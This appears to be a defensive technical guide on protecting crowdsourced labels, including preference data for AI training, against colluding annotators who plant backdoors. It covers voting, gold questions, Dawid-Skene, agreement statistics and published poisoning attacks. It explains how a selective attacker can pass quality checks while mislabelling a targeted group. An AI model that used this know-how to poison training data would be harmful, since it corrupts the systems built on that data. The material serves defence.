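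A requester can ask for each item to be assigned at random, with a different order for each annotator and no shared batch numbers. It can then check this by counting how many items each pair of accounts has in common. If 100 annotators provide three labels on each of 5,000 trucks, random assignment gives each pair about three trucks in common on average. If a pair shares 100, the overlap is not due to chance, though it may have an innocent cause, such as working the same shift.

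Counting the labels on each item is also worthwhile, because voting cannot protect an item that has only one. In another forum post, which begins *Is there a way to ensure*, a customer who had ordered three labels per item from Mechanical Turk reported that only a very small portion of the items had received all three.

### When a second annotator sees the first answer

A vote provides independent evidence only if annotators cannot see one another's answers. The annotation platform Encord hides each annotator's answers from the others, but a reviewer then compares them and can choose the best one, which gives the reviewer more power than any single annotator. In the example with three votes, about 1,355 of the 5,000 trucks have at least one "deer" vote. A colluding reviewer who handles all of them could choose "deer" every time, even where two honest annotators said "truck".

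An honest reviewer is still useful, but reviewing someone else's label is a weaker check than labelling the item independently. A reviewer will object to a truck labelled "deer", but may accept a colleague's preference for answer B over answer A as reasonable, even if they would have chosen A themselves. For such judgement calls, the requester gets better evidence if the second annotator chooses before seeing the first annotator's answer.

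### Objective and subjective labels

Redundancy works best on objective labels, which have a right answer that annotators can recognise. An honest annotator who sees a clear photograph of a truck will reject the label "deer". If each honest annotator has an error rate of 2%, three of them will disagree on about 6% of the pictures, few enough for a reviewer to check every dispute.

Some objective questions are too difficult for this. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of animals that look alike, annotators were right only about 66% of the time on average. Majority voting gave the right answer for 67.5% of the pictures when each had one label, 67.1% with two and 80.7% with about five. A second label did not help because two annotators who disagree have no majority. At least one annotator was wrong on about 78% of the pictures, so an attacker's false label would be one of many wrong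 labels.

Subjective labels have no single right answer, so even a careful second annotator may agree with the attacker. Suppose 75% of honest annotators prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. Two of them would agree about 63% of the time, which is within the usual range of 60% to 75% reported in *TaP*. The table shows how one attacker who always chooses B changes the result.

| Votes | Chance that B wins, all annotators honest | Chance that B wins, one attacker |
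|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 44% |
| Five | 10% | 26% |

The attacker needs no accomplice and leaves little trace, because three honest annotators would split on 56% of such comparisons anyway. A dissenting vote is also weak evidence about the person who cast it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that people who disagree about which answer is better often weigh accuracy, brevity or empathy differently, and that these differences are not errors.

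More labels per item make disagreement easier to interpret. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used only items with at least four labels, because one dissent among three could be a wrong click. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes on an item might be 100 times less likely than one. A second dissenting vote therefore helps to rule out an accident, but both dissenters may sincerely prefer the answer they chose.

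When opinions vary widely, a stable result can require far more votes per item than most requesters buy. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many people should rate each item when comparing AI systems. On one measure, the best number was 9 or 20 for a dataset about toxic language and 40 or 100 for DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. The higher number in each pair came from methods that accounted for each rater's habits. These figures concern evaluation, and training can tolerate noisier labels, but they suggest that three votes are weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

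### How many labels requesters buy

Three annotators per item is the most common default. Ground Truth defaults to three for classifying text or images and five for drawing boxes around objects. The service is now open only to existing customers, according to AWS's *Annotation consolidation*. Encord also defaults to three. Kili lets the requester choose both the number of labels and the share of items that get more than one.

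Dataset creators often don't report how they settled disagreements between annotators, so someone who trains on a public dataset may be unable to tell how many annotators would have had to collude to corrupt a label. Klie and colleagues found that 34% of applicable publications reported majority voting, while 46% left their method unclear. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers from 2018 to 2025. Among rating tasks on social and subjective topics, half used majority voting and a quarter kept the whole distribution of answers.

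The number of annotators per item varies most among preference datasets. Anthropic's 2022 data had one judgement per comparison. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which NVIDIA ordered through Scale AI, had up to five annotators per sample and kept the annotations of the three who agreed most closely. The vendor then had at least two people review each annotation. *HPSv3* (2025) collected 9 to 19 judgements per pair of generated images for most of its sources and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%.

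Other recent work uses fewer annotators per item. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) had three of 46 contractors judge each comparison. *MER 2026*, a competition on recognising emotions in videos, picked three of five annotators at random for each test sample and kept only the 380 of 1,000 samples on which they reached consensus. The larger of its two training sets, with 2,096 samples against 574, still had a single annotator per sample.

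*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators judged each of about 40,000 comparisons. NVIDIA again kept the three closest judgements, and it discarded a comparison if even one annotator marked both answers as invalid. That rule lets one person remove a comparison from the dataset, but the large workforce limits how many comparisons each person sees. More than 6,400 annotators took part, so each judged roughly 20 to 30 on average. The average was 75 in HelpSteer2, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), and 225 in MultiPref, a preference dataset with only 189 annotators.

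The project used separate pools for science, programming and languages other than English. Its Indonesian part contains about 170 comparisons, which only Indonesian speakers could judge. If 30 people did that work, with random assignment and three votes per comparison, someone with ten accounts would make up a third of the pool and control about a quarter of the Indonesian comparisons. If all 6,400 people had worked in one pool under the same rules, those ten accounts would have controlled less than one comparison in the whole dataset. A requester should therefore calculate f among the people who can label a particular kind of item, not across the whole workforce.

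## Write gold questions that test the right items

Gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows, can expose attackers whom redundancy misses. A colluding group that wins the vote on an item can still fail a gold question, and gold questions work even when each item gets only one label. Whether they expose someone who plants a backdoor depends on which items the requester uses as gold questions.

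### The quiz, the hidden questions and the pass mark

A platform can use gold questions at two points. New annotators first take a quiz made up entirely of gold questions. Those who pass start the real work, where more gold questions appear among the ordinary items, and they must keep their score on these above a pass mark.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) lists the defaults of Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform that Appen later bought. Annotators first took a ten-question quiz, then worked on pages that each had nine ordinary items and one gold question. They had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that by default the quiz is as long as one page and each page contains one gold question. In Appen's newer tool, the requester sets the quiz length, the frequency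 of gold questions and the pass mark, according to the *Guide to Test Questions in Quality Flow*.

An annotator who fails the quiz gets no pay and can never work on that job. If an annotator's score later falls below the pass mark, the platform removes them, leaves their labels out of the results and collects replacement labels from someone else, according to Appen's *Quality Management*.

These rules work well against people who don't do the work. Someone who guesses at random among ten classes has about one chance in 110,000 of getting at least seven of the ten quiz questions right. On a yes-or-no task the chance is 17%, but the hidden questions would soon catch most of the guessers who passed the quiz.

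### Why a selective annotator passes

Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures show a truck with a ladder on its roof. An annotator labels every one of these "deer" and is 98% accurate on everything else. If the requester picks gold questions at random, about 0.1% of them will show ladder trucks. The chance that 200 gold questions include at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

Even if a ladder truck appears among the 200 gold questions, missing it lowers the annotator's score by half a percentage point, and a 70% pass mark allows 60 misses. The requester would need about 3,000 random gold questions for a 95% chance of including at least one ladder truck.

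Appen says most jobs have 50 to 100 gold questions. Everyone on a job draws from the same pool, and a random pool of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no ladder truck. In that case, no worker is tested on ladder trucks, however long they work.

With one gold question per page, a worker who answers 200 gold questions also labels about 1,700 ordinary pictures. If the pictures are assigned at random, only about two of them show ladder trucks. But a specialist who receives all 100 ladder truck pictures can mislabel every one, with only an 18% chance that any of 200 randomly chosen gold questions shows a ladder truck.

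The requester can improve the odds of detection by reserving 10% of the gold questions, about 20 in 200, for groups of items that an attacker might target. This doesn't require buying more gold questions. The table compares the results if all 20 show ladder trucks with the results if the requester has to spread them over ten suspect groups.

| How the requester picks 200 gold questions | Expected ladder trucks | Chance of at least one | Attacker's overall score |
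|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 18% | 98% |
| 10% from ten groups, including ladder trucks | 2 | 87% | 97% |
| 10% from ladder trucks alone | 20 | nearly 100% | 88% |

The attacker passes in every row, and would clear a pass mark of 85% even with all 20 ladder trucks wrong. The requester therefore has to score each group separately. An honest annotator with 98% accuracy would usually miss none or one of 20, so a score of 0 out of 20 stands out. With only two ladder trucks among the gold questions, the same honest annotator would miss both about once in 2,500 cases, unless the pictures are confusing. Two misses are too few for an accusation, but they are enough reason to check every ladder truck that annotator has labelled.

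Targeted gold also makes each false label riskier. In the version with ten groups, an average page contains 0.01 gold ladder trucks and 0.009 ordinary ones. More than half the ladder trucks an annotator sees are therefore gold, compared with a tenth when the gold is random. An attacker who notices that ladder trucks are oddly common still can't tell which ones are gold, and can expect to miss about one gold question for each false label.

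Making gold questions from the dataset's own pictures also leaves the attacker fewer pictures to mislabel, because an expert has to label 20 of the 100 ladder trucks. If those 20 enter the training set with their correct labels, they weaken the link between ladders and "deer" too.

### Choosing the groups without knowing the trigger

A requester can't list every possible trigger, but it usually knows which mistakes an outsider would profit from. For example, the seller of a banned product would profit if a filter let it through. These mistakes show which source classes and target labels an attacker is likely to choose. The requester can then divide each source class by things an annotator can see, such as nearby objects, weather or location, because an annotator can use these as triggers without editing the pictures. Classes that only a few people label need extra gold questions.

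This approach works less well if the trigger is invisible in the training pictures, as with FLIP's stripes, because there is no visible group to test. But the false labels that Dey and Islam examined still covered about a quarter of all trucks. An annotator who mislabelled that share would get about five of 20 gold trucks wrong, which an honest annotator with 98% accuracy would almost never do. An annotator who mislabelled one truck in ten would get about two wrong, as would roughly 6% of honest annotators.

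An older experiment suggests that requesters can give gold a different distribution from the rest of the data without spoiling the labels, although the usual advice seems to discourage targeted gold. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold should have the same format and distribution as the other data, so that annotators treat both alike. In the older experiment, *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had crowdworkers judge whether products matched a shopper's search. About 83% of the test items had the answer "not matching". Majority votes were right 85% of the time when the gold had nearly the same skew, and 87.7% when it was split about evenly between "matching" and "not matching". Individual annotators did slightly better with the skewed gold, at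 79% against 75%. However, someone who answered "not matching" every time would pass a test made of skewed gold if the pass mark were 70%.

Gold questions for preference labels need more care because many comparisons have no certain answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues picked the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about. They then tested 90 annotators with these realistic questions and with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than mistakes on the obvious checks.

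That method leaves close comparisons untested, and an attacker could put all the false labels there. A reward model trained on poisoned comparisons might also be confidently wrong about the ones that matter, so an expert should confirm the model's choices, as the researchers also suggest. Gold questions help even less when annotators write their own prompts, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 data. The requester prepares gold prompts in advance, so they will not contain a secret word that only the attacker knows.

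### More gold, fresh gold or fewer annotators

Checco and colleagues showed that colluding workers can learn to tell gold questions from ordinary items. An attacker who knew which questions were gold could plant false labels in the other items without failing a test. Honest workers may do little harm with the same knowledge. When Checco and colleagues openly marked the gold questions in another experiment, crowdworkers' average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and their accuracy on the unmarked items did not fall.

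One response is to use more gold questions. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% of all questions would add 54% to the cost of a crowdsourcing job, assuming that the expert who writes them costs over four times as much as a crowdworker. Paying crowdworkers to answer gold questions is cheap by comparison. In Appen's example, three labels on each of 1,000 items cost $33.60 before fees, at ten cents a page, and would cost $30 without a gold question on each page.

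A requester who cares only about average accuracy has little reason to pay for so much gold. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied people who estimate quantities such as prices and may consistently guess too high or too low. If each person answers ℓ questions, of which k are gold, the average squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

The requester needs enough gold questions to measure each person's bias, but every gold question leaves one less answer for the real items. When each person answers 100 questions, the best number of gold questions is nine, and one is about as bad as 50. In general, the best number is close to the square root of the number of questions each person answers, or about 71 for someone who answers 5,000. If the requester picked those 71 at random, the chance of including a ladder truck would be only 7%. The square-root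 rule minimises average error, which a few false labels in a rare group hardly change.

Adding gold questions also helps less when annotators adjust to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues model an annotator who saves effort by doing just well enough to earn a bonus. With n gold questions, the remaining variance in who passes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas for an annotator of fixed quality it would shrink exponentially. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 would cut the variance by only about 56%. Someone planting a backdoor has a different motive but can also do just well enough to pass.

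The size of the gold pool also roughly limits how much one account can label, because by default Appen shows each gold question to an annotator only once. With 100 gold questions and pages of ten, the quiz uses ten gold questions and the other 90 allow 90 pages with one gold question each, or 810 ordinary labels. Appen's newer tool can let annotators continue after they run out of gold questions, but a requester worried about backdoors should leave that option off, because everything those annotators label from then on is untested.

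Fresh gold questions help because workers may recognise and flag questions that keep coming back from a small pool, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes. Checco and colleagues simulated a system that always served the least-used gold question, and it made no significant difference. They consider it better to have a program generate new questions each time, but designing these carefully adds to the initial cost. The requester can also keep gold questions secret by not showing annotators the correct answer after a miss, but then honest annotators no longer learn from their mistakes.

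Requesters can get new gold questions more cheaply from the annotation work itself. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small expert-made set and adding items on which enough workers agree. The requester has to pay for several labels on each new gold question, and a colluding group could turn its own false label into gold. If the group makes up 10% of the annotators and the requester accepts any item on which at least two of three annotators agree, the group could corrupt 2.8% of the new gold. Honest annotators who labeled those trucks "truck" would then lose points. Requiring all three to agree reduces the figure to 0.1%, and an expert can check the most important items. Items that workers agree on also tend to be easy, and the same paper found very little difference between good and poor workers on easy tasks.

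Finally, a requester can keep fewer annotators for longer. Checco and colleagues favour this because it requires fewer entry quizzes, exposes less of the gold and gives people time to improve. If 20 people label 5,000 items each, instead of 100 people labelling 1,000 each, the number of quiz answers falls from 1,000 to 200. But each person's share of the dataset rises from 1% to 5%, and a group needs four members instead of 20 to control a fifth of the labels. A persistent attacker with a good record benefits most from this. The requester would also need to cap each person's labels within a class and use gold from the groups at risk.

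### What gold and pass marks cost honest annotators

Raising the pass mark appeals to requesters because it adds almost nothing to their costs. The next table shows how likely people with different levels of true accuracy are to pass a ten-question quiz.

| True accuracy | 70% pass mark | 80% pass mark | 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 98% | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 98% |

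With a pass mark of 90%, a quarter of the annotators who are right nine times out of ten fail. The annotator who mislabels ladder trucks (bottom row) passes almost every time. A stricter pass mark can therefore increase an attacker's share of the workforce by excluding honest people.

Wrong gold answers have a similar effect. With a pass mark of 70%, one wrong answer in the quiz key lowers the chance that an annotator with 80% accuracy passes from 88% to 74%, and two wrong answers lower it to 50%. Annotators who fail this way have worked without pay. In the study by Le and colleagues, 33 of the 149 crowdworkers who took the unpaid entry test failed it, and the results don't show how many of them were honest.

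Entry rules based on past work can also be unfair. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) examines requirements that workers have completed a certain number of tasks, which can leave newcomers doing poorly paid work to qualify for better jobs. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) points out that a requester that rejects everyone's work after bad results lowers the approval scores of good workers and harms its own reputation.

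To help catch bad gold questions, Appen lets annotators contest them and shows the requester how often people missed or contested each one. If too many people miss or contest a question, the platform pauses the job, according to Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*. In the newer tool, correcting or disabling a bad question updates the scores of those who missed it, and people wrongly shut out because of it can return. Appen also suggests accepting more than one answer to a subjective question, which is fairer but means the question no longer tests the difference between the accepted answers.

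Gold questions from the groups at risk need the most careful checking, because unusual items are often difficult. Suppose honest annotators label ladder trucks correctly only 90% of the time. Nearly a third of them would miss three or more of 20 gold questions on ladder trucks, but only about 4% would miss five or more. A requester could set the limit at five misses and have an expert review the labels of anyone who reaches it before deciding whether to dismiss that person. An attacker who mislabels half the ladder trucks would reach that limit more than 99% of the time.

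## Measure agreement and model each annotator's reliability

Gold questions test only a small part of an annotator's work, while agreement statistics use every item that more than one person has labelled. The simplest statistic gives each annotator one score. More elaborate models estimate every annotator's reliability and the correct labels together.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who guess at random among ten equally common classes will still agree on 10% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

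κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement is the sum, over all classes, of the share of items one annotator assigned to that class times the share the other assigned to it. With ten balanced classes, it is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1.

Suppose an honest annotator agrees with an expert's reference labels on 95% of pictures. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.944. A second annotator is equally able but deliberately labels a truck as "deer" in another 1.5% of the pictures. The table compares them on 500 pictures, 50 from each class.

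| | Honest annotator | With 1.5 points of deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | 95% | 93.5% |
| Kappa | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| Wrong labels | 25 | about 33 |
| Trucks labelled "deer" | 0.3 | about 8 |

On 500 pictures, the honest annotator's kappa has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 0.011. The gap between the two kappas is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to act on. If the reference labels come from another annotator who is 95% accurate rather than from an expert, that annotator's mistakes shrink the gap to about one standard error.

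With a larger sample of about 1,400 shared pictures, a requester could flag the second annotator 80% of the time while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones, or about five people in a workforce of 100. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 honest annotators and raising detection to 95% would take about 5,200 pictures.

Even this assumes that every honest annotator is right exactly 95% of the time. In practice, some honest annotators are right 93.5% of the time, and a larger sample won't separate their kappa from the attacker's.

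The last row of the table is much more useful. With ten classes there are 90 possible confusions, such as truck for deer or cat for dog. If the requester flags anyone who makes the same confusion at least five times in these 500 pictures, the rule flags the attacker about 90% of the time and an honest annotator about once in 1,000. But honest mistakes cluster on similar classes, so the requester should compare each count with other annotators' counts for the same confusion. An attacker who mislabels far fewer trucks would stay below the limit.

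Agreement can be low on difficult tasks even without misconduct. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a project on detecting unsupported claims in AI-written text, five annotators who had passed a 42-claim screening test compared claims with source articles. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score that works for more than two people, was 0.49. It rose to 0.68 on the 56% of claims where no annotator reported being unsure. Asking annotators to mark their uncertainty helps a requester decide which disagreements to investigate first.

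### The Dawid-Skene model

Kappa measures how much annotators agree but does not determine the final label. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates both each annotator's reliability and the correct label. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. The "truck" row records how often that person labels a truck "truck", "deer" and so on.

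Neither the true classes nor the matrices are known at the start, so the model estimates them in turn:

1. It takes a provisional label for each picture, often the majority vote.
2. It fills in each annotator's matrix by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
3. It uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for each picture.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

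In the third step, the probability that a picture belongs to a class is proportional to

(share of pictures in the class) × (product of the annotators' rates of giving their answers when that class is true)

On a yes-or-no question, a "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1, or nine. A "yes" from someone who guesses at random leaves the odds unchanged. A "yes" from a saboteur who is right only 10% of the time divides the odds by nine, so each of the saboteur's false answers is evidence for the true one.

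An attacker with a good record can benefit from the same arithmetic. In a hypothetical case, three people judge whether two product listings describe the same item. Two honest annotators, each right 80% of the time, answer "yes". An attacker who is right 97% of the time on other items falsely answers "no". The honest answers multiply the odds of "yes" by 4 × 4, or 16, while the attacker's answer multiplies the odds of "no" by about 32. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the model outputs "no" at odds of about two to one, although a majority vote would give "yes". A third honest annotator with the same accuracy answering "yes" would reverse the model's result.

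The full matrix offers some protection because it records each kind of mistake separately. If the model has the right class for the 500 trucks, it estimates that the annotator who labels 50 of them "deer", and is otherwise 98% accurate, calls about 10% of trucks "deer". A "deer" label from this annotator then multiplies the odds of deer over truck by only about ten, compared with 440 for an honest annotator.

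That protection weakens when the attacker targets a small part of a class. If only five of the 500 trucks have ladders on the roof and the attacker mislabels those five, the multiplier is still about 80. Every "deer" answer the attacker gives for a ladder truck is false, but the model has one row for all trucks, so it assumes the same error rate for each of them. And if a colluding group wins the initial majority vote on the ladder trucks, the model starts with false labels for them.

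Requesters also use the model to decide which annotators to keep. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), researchers used it after the first round to remove several low-performing annotators. This would not remove an attacker who labels almost everything accurately.

### Attacks on reliability models

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether attackers could get the Dawid-Skene model to rate them as reliable. They added simulated attackers to three real sets of crowdsourced labels. These attackers agreed with honest workers on items whose labels they were unlikely to overturn and gave false answers on items where they had a better chance.

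In one dataset, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment. Two disguised attackers who each labelled 250 photographs, slightly fewer than the average worker, changed over 10% of the final labels. When attackers made up 27% of the workforce, they changed nearly half. Attackers who always contradicted the consensus or answered at random had little effect. On a dataset of 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, even the disguised attackers changed at most about 2% of the final labels.

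When attackers made up 5% of the workforce, the model gave the disguised ones high reliability scores, rated those who guessed at about 0.5, and rated those who always contradicted other workers very low. A requester who used these scores to look for attackers would find only the crude ones.

For their main results, Miao and colleagues assume that the attackers know every honest worker's label. They suggest that an attacker could intercept the labels on their way to the platform. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attackers knew the labels on only 30% of the items.

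In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped a different assumption, that attackers know which aggregation rule the requester uses. Their attackers designed answers to mislead a substitute rule, such as Dawid-Skene, and could also choose which items to label. The researchers tested the attacks against eight aggregation rules on four datasets, with five attackers in each.

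The attackers made up 3% to 6% of the workers, but each labelled half the items. The next table shows their resulting share of the labels.

| Dataset | Share of workers | Share of labels | Correct results overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Order of events | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |

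The damage follows the attackers' share of the labels much more closely than their share of the workforce. In the product dataset, each attacker labelled about 4,160 items, 29 times the average for honest workers. A limit on how many items each person could label would have prevented that, and random assignment would have stopped the attackers from choosing disputed items.

In a separate test with ten random gold questions, attackers scored higher than honest workers on two datasets and lower on the other two. The attackers' average scores ranged from 74% to 91%, so they would typically have passed a 70% threshold on all four.

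All these attackers wanted to make as many final labels wrong as possible, so they could target any items on which honest workers disagreed. Someone planting a backdoor needs particular items to get a particular wrong label, and honest workers may agree strongly on those items. None of these experiments trained a model on the corrupted labels, so their success rates do not measure how often a backdoor would work. The experiments do show that an attacker can earn a high reliability score on some items and use it to influence the labels on other items.

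Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods in simulations where attackers answered falsely only on chosen items, which is closer to a backdoor. Dawid-Skene had been one of the strongest methods against attackers who were always wrong. Against selective attackers, its overall accuracy stayed high, but its accuracy on the targeted items was among the worst. It began to detect the attackers again when they targeted a large enough share of the items.

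The two most resistant methods were a neural network that does not explicitly score each worker and a version of majority voting that penalises workers on disputed items. Since no method was best against every attack, a requester could run both Dawid-Skene and a simple majority vote and have an expert examine the items where they differ. That comparison would have exposed the false "no" in the example of the two product listings, but it would not expose a false label that also won the majority vote.

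### Defences for numerical ratings

Some annotators give a number instead of choosing a class, for example when they rate a chatbot's answer. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who push the final ratings of chosen items as far from their original values as they can.

One test used ten worker ratings of the emotion in each of 700 texts, on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were attackers, the average squared error on the targeted texts reached 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of about ten points on the 200-point scale.

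The first of their two defences sorts an item's ratings from low to high, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. A few extreme ratings have little influence because they fall in the outer groups. The second defence measures how much the results change when the requester leaves out each worker, then removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error more than the first, but it assumes that the requester knows an attack is under way and how many attackers there are.

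Neither defence is easy to apply to a backdoor planted through class labels. The first relies on a median, which labels such as "truck" and "deer" don't have, so it works only for ratings. The second averages a worker's influence over everything they rated, and someone who distorts 50 of 5,000 items has little influence on average. Even for ratings, both defences weaken as the number of attackers grows. When 30% of workers were attackers, the first still left an average squared error of 14.57 on a dataset of temperature forecasts.

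### What the mathematical guarantees cover

In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) prove that an aggregation method will work however the attackers behave. They start from the fact that if honest annotators err independently, the expected kappa between two of them is the product of their kappas against the truth. Two annotators who each score 0.944 should therefore have a kappa of 0.892 with each other. A requester can infer each person's skill from the agreement between many pairs, without knowing any correct answers.

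An attacker can distort every pair they belong to, so the method discards the highest and lowest values each time it updates an estimate. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it can recover the honest annotators' skills when about 16% of a very large workforce is malicious. When they added simulated attackers to 17 real datasets, the method beat its competitors on 16. Without the attackers, other methods did better on some of the datasets.

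The proof assumes that the requester assigns tasks at random and that each measured pair of annotators shares enough tasks. It also assumes that each honest annotator is equally accurate on every task, which rarely holds when some pictures are blurred. More importantly for a backdoor, the guarantee covers the honest annotators' skills, not the label on each item. An attacker who is accurate on nearly every item also gets a high skill estimate, and so a heavy vote.

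*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a setting where most workers may be malicious and may collude. A requester wants to select the best items from a large collection and rates a few of them personally. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. Attackers may form other clusters, but only a few clusters can be that large, and the requester uses their own ratings to choose which one to trust.

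The requester's ratings are essential when honest raters are in the minority. Without them, attackers could copy the honest raters' pattern of answers but apply it to the wrong items, and nothing in the data would distinguish the two groups. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank items in roughly the same order as the requester.

The guarantee is that the average quality of the selected items will be at most ε below the best possible. The number of ratings the proof requires from each worker grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. The requester's own work grows roughly with 1/ε², so it only about quadruples. Neither depends on the size of the dataset. However, 50 bad items among 50,000 selected lower the average quality by at most 0.1%, so a selection containing them would still satisfy a guarantee of ε = 1%. In one of the experiments on image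 classifiers, 50 false labels were enough to plant a backdoor.

### Pairs who agree too often

A requester can also use the product rule to look for collusion. Two honest annotators with 95% accuracy who label the same 500 pictures should agree on about 451 of them, give or take seven. If two accounts agree on all 500, one person may be submitting the same answers from both.

Careful colluders would coordinate only their false labels. If they give the same false label to 1.5% of the pictures and work independently on the rest, they agree on about 452 of 500, almost the same as an honest pair. Their shared mistakes distinguish them far better than their overall agreement does. Two honest annotators who err at random will choose the same wrong label about once in 3,600 pictures, while the colluders do so seven or eight times in 500. To count these shared mistakes, the requester needs correct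 answers from an expert or from enough other annotators to outvote the pair. The count should exclude pictures that many people get wrong.

When pictures are assigned at random, most pairs of annotators share too little work for this test. If 100 annotators provide three labels for each of 50,000 pictures, an average pair has only about 30 pictures in common, and two colluders would share fewer than one false label on average. The requester also has to compare 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 1,000 will flag about five honest pairs. A requester can respond to a first warning by sending both accounts the same few hundred pictures from the suspect class, mixed with other work.

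*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a more general method that allows attackers' answers to depend on one another. It assumes that attackers have not seen the honest annotators' answers and that honest annotators do better than chance. The first assumption may fail for vendor staff who can open the results.

### Changes over time

An attacker can label honestly until the requester trusts them, then start labelling dishonestly. The standard Dawid-Skene model uses one confusion matrix per annotator for the whole job, so it averages the honest and dishonest periods together. Tahmasebian and colleagues tested only attackers with fixed behaviour and list changing behaviour as an open problem.

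Suppose an annotator labels 50 trucks a week for ten weeks, honestly for the first eight, then labels half the trucks "deer" in the last two. That is 10% of all the trucks. If a reviewer rechecks ten trucks a week, about five will be wrong in each of the last two weeks, after almost none in the first eight. Comparing each annotator with their own earlier work also helps reveal an account that has changed hands. An attacker who spreads the same 50 false labels evenly over the ten weeks shows no such change.

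Platforms already have some time-based controls. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) used daily task limits and blocked annotators based on their response times, in a workforce of 1,436 people. Response-time rules mainly catch people who rush. A daily limit slows an attacker down and gives the requester time to compare one day's labels with the next day's.

### Answers copied from a chatbot

Agreement is misleading when several annotators copy from the same AI model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Unusually fast work had tipped off 28 of them, and about a third had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

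*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to multiple-choice labels, which leave no text to examine. Peer prediction scores people by comparing their answers with other people's, without needing to know the correct ones. The requester has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within a group, an annotator gains a point for agreeing with another annotator on the same question and loses one if their answers to two different questions match.

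Someone who copies answers from a model that answers exactly as the requester's model does will give the same answer to every question in a group. They match a colleague as often on different questions as on the same one, so their score averages about zero. An annotator who reads the questions notices differences between them that the model missed, and tends to agree with other careful readers about those differences.

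The researchers tested the method on comments that crowdworkers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on preference labels. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

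| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference labels | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The improvement was largest for preference labels, where honest people often disagree. In the worst tenth of the preference tests, Dawid-Skene scored 0.41 or less, meaning it tended to rate cheats above honest annotators. The new method scored 0.77 or above in nine out of ten tests. Some honest annotators still scored below the average cheat, so a low score should lead to a review rather than automatic dismissal.

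The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheating annotators. It also needs honest annotators to notice things that the model does not. On clear photographs of trucks, a current model and an honest annotator may give nearly identical answers, making it hard to tell who copied the model.

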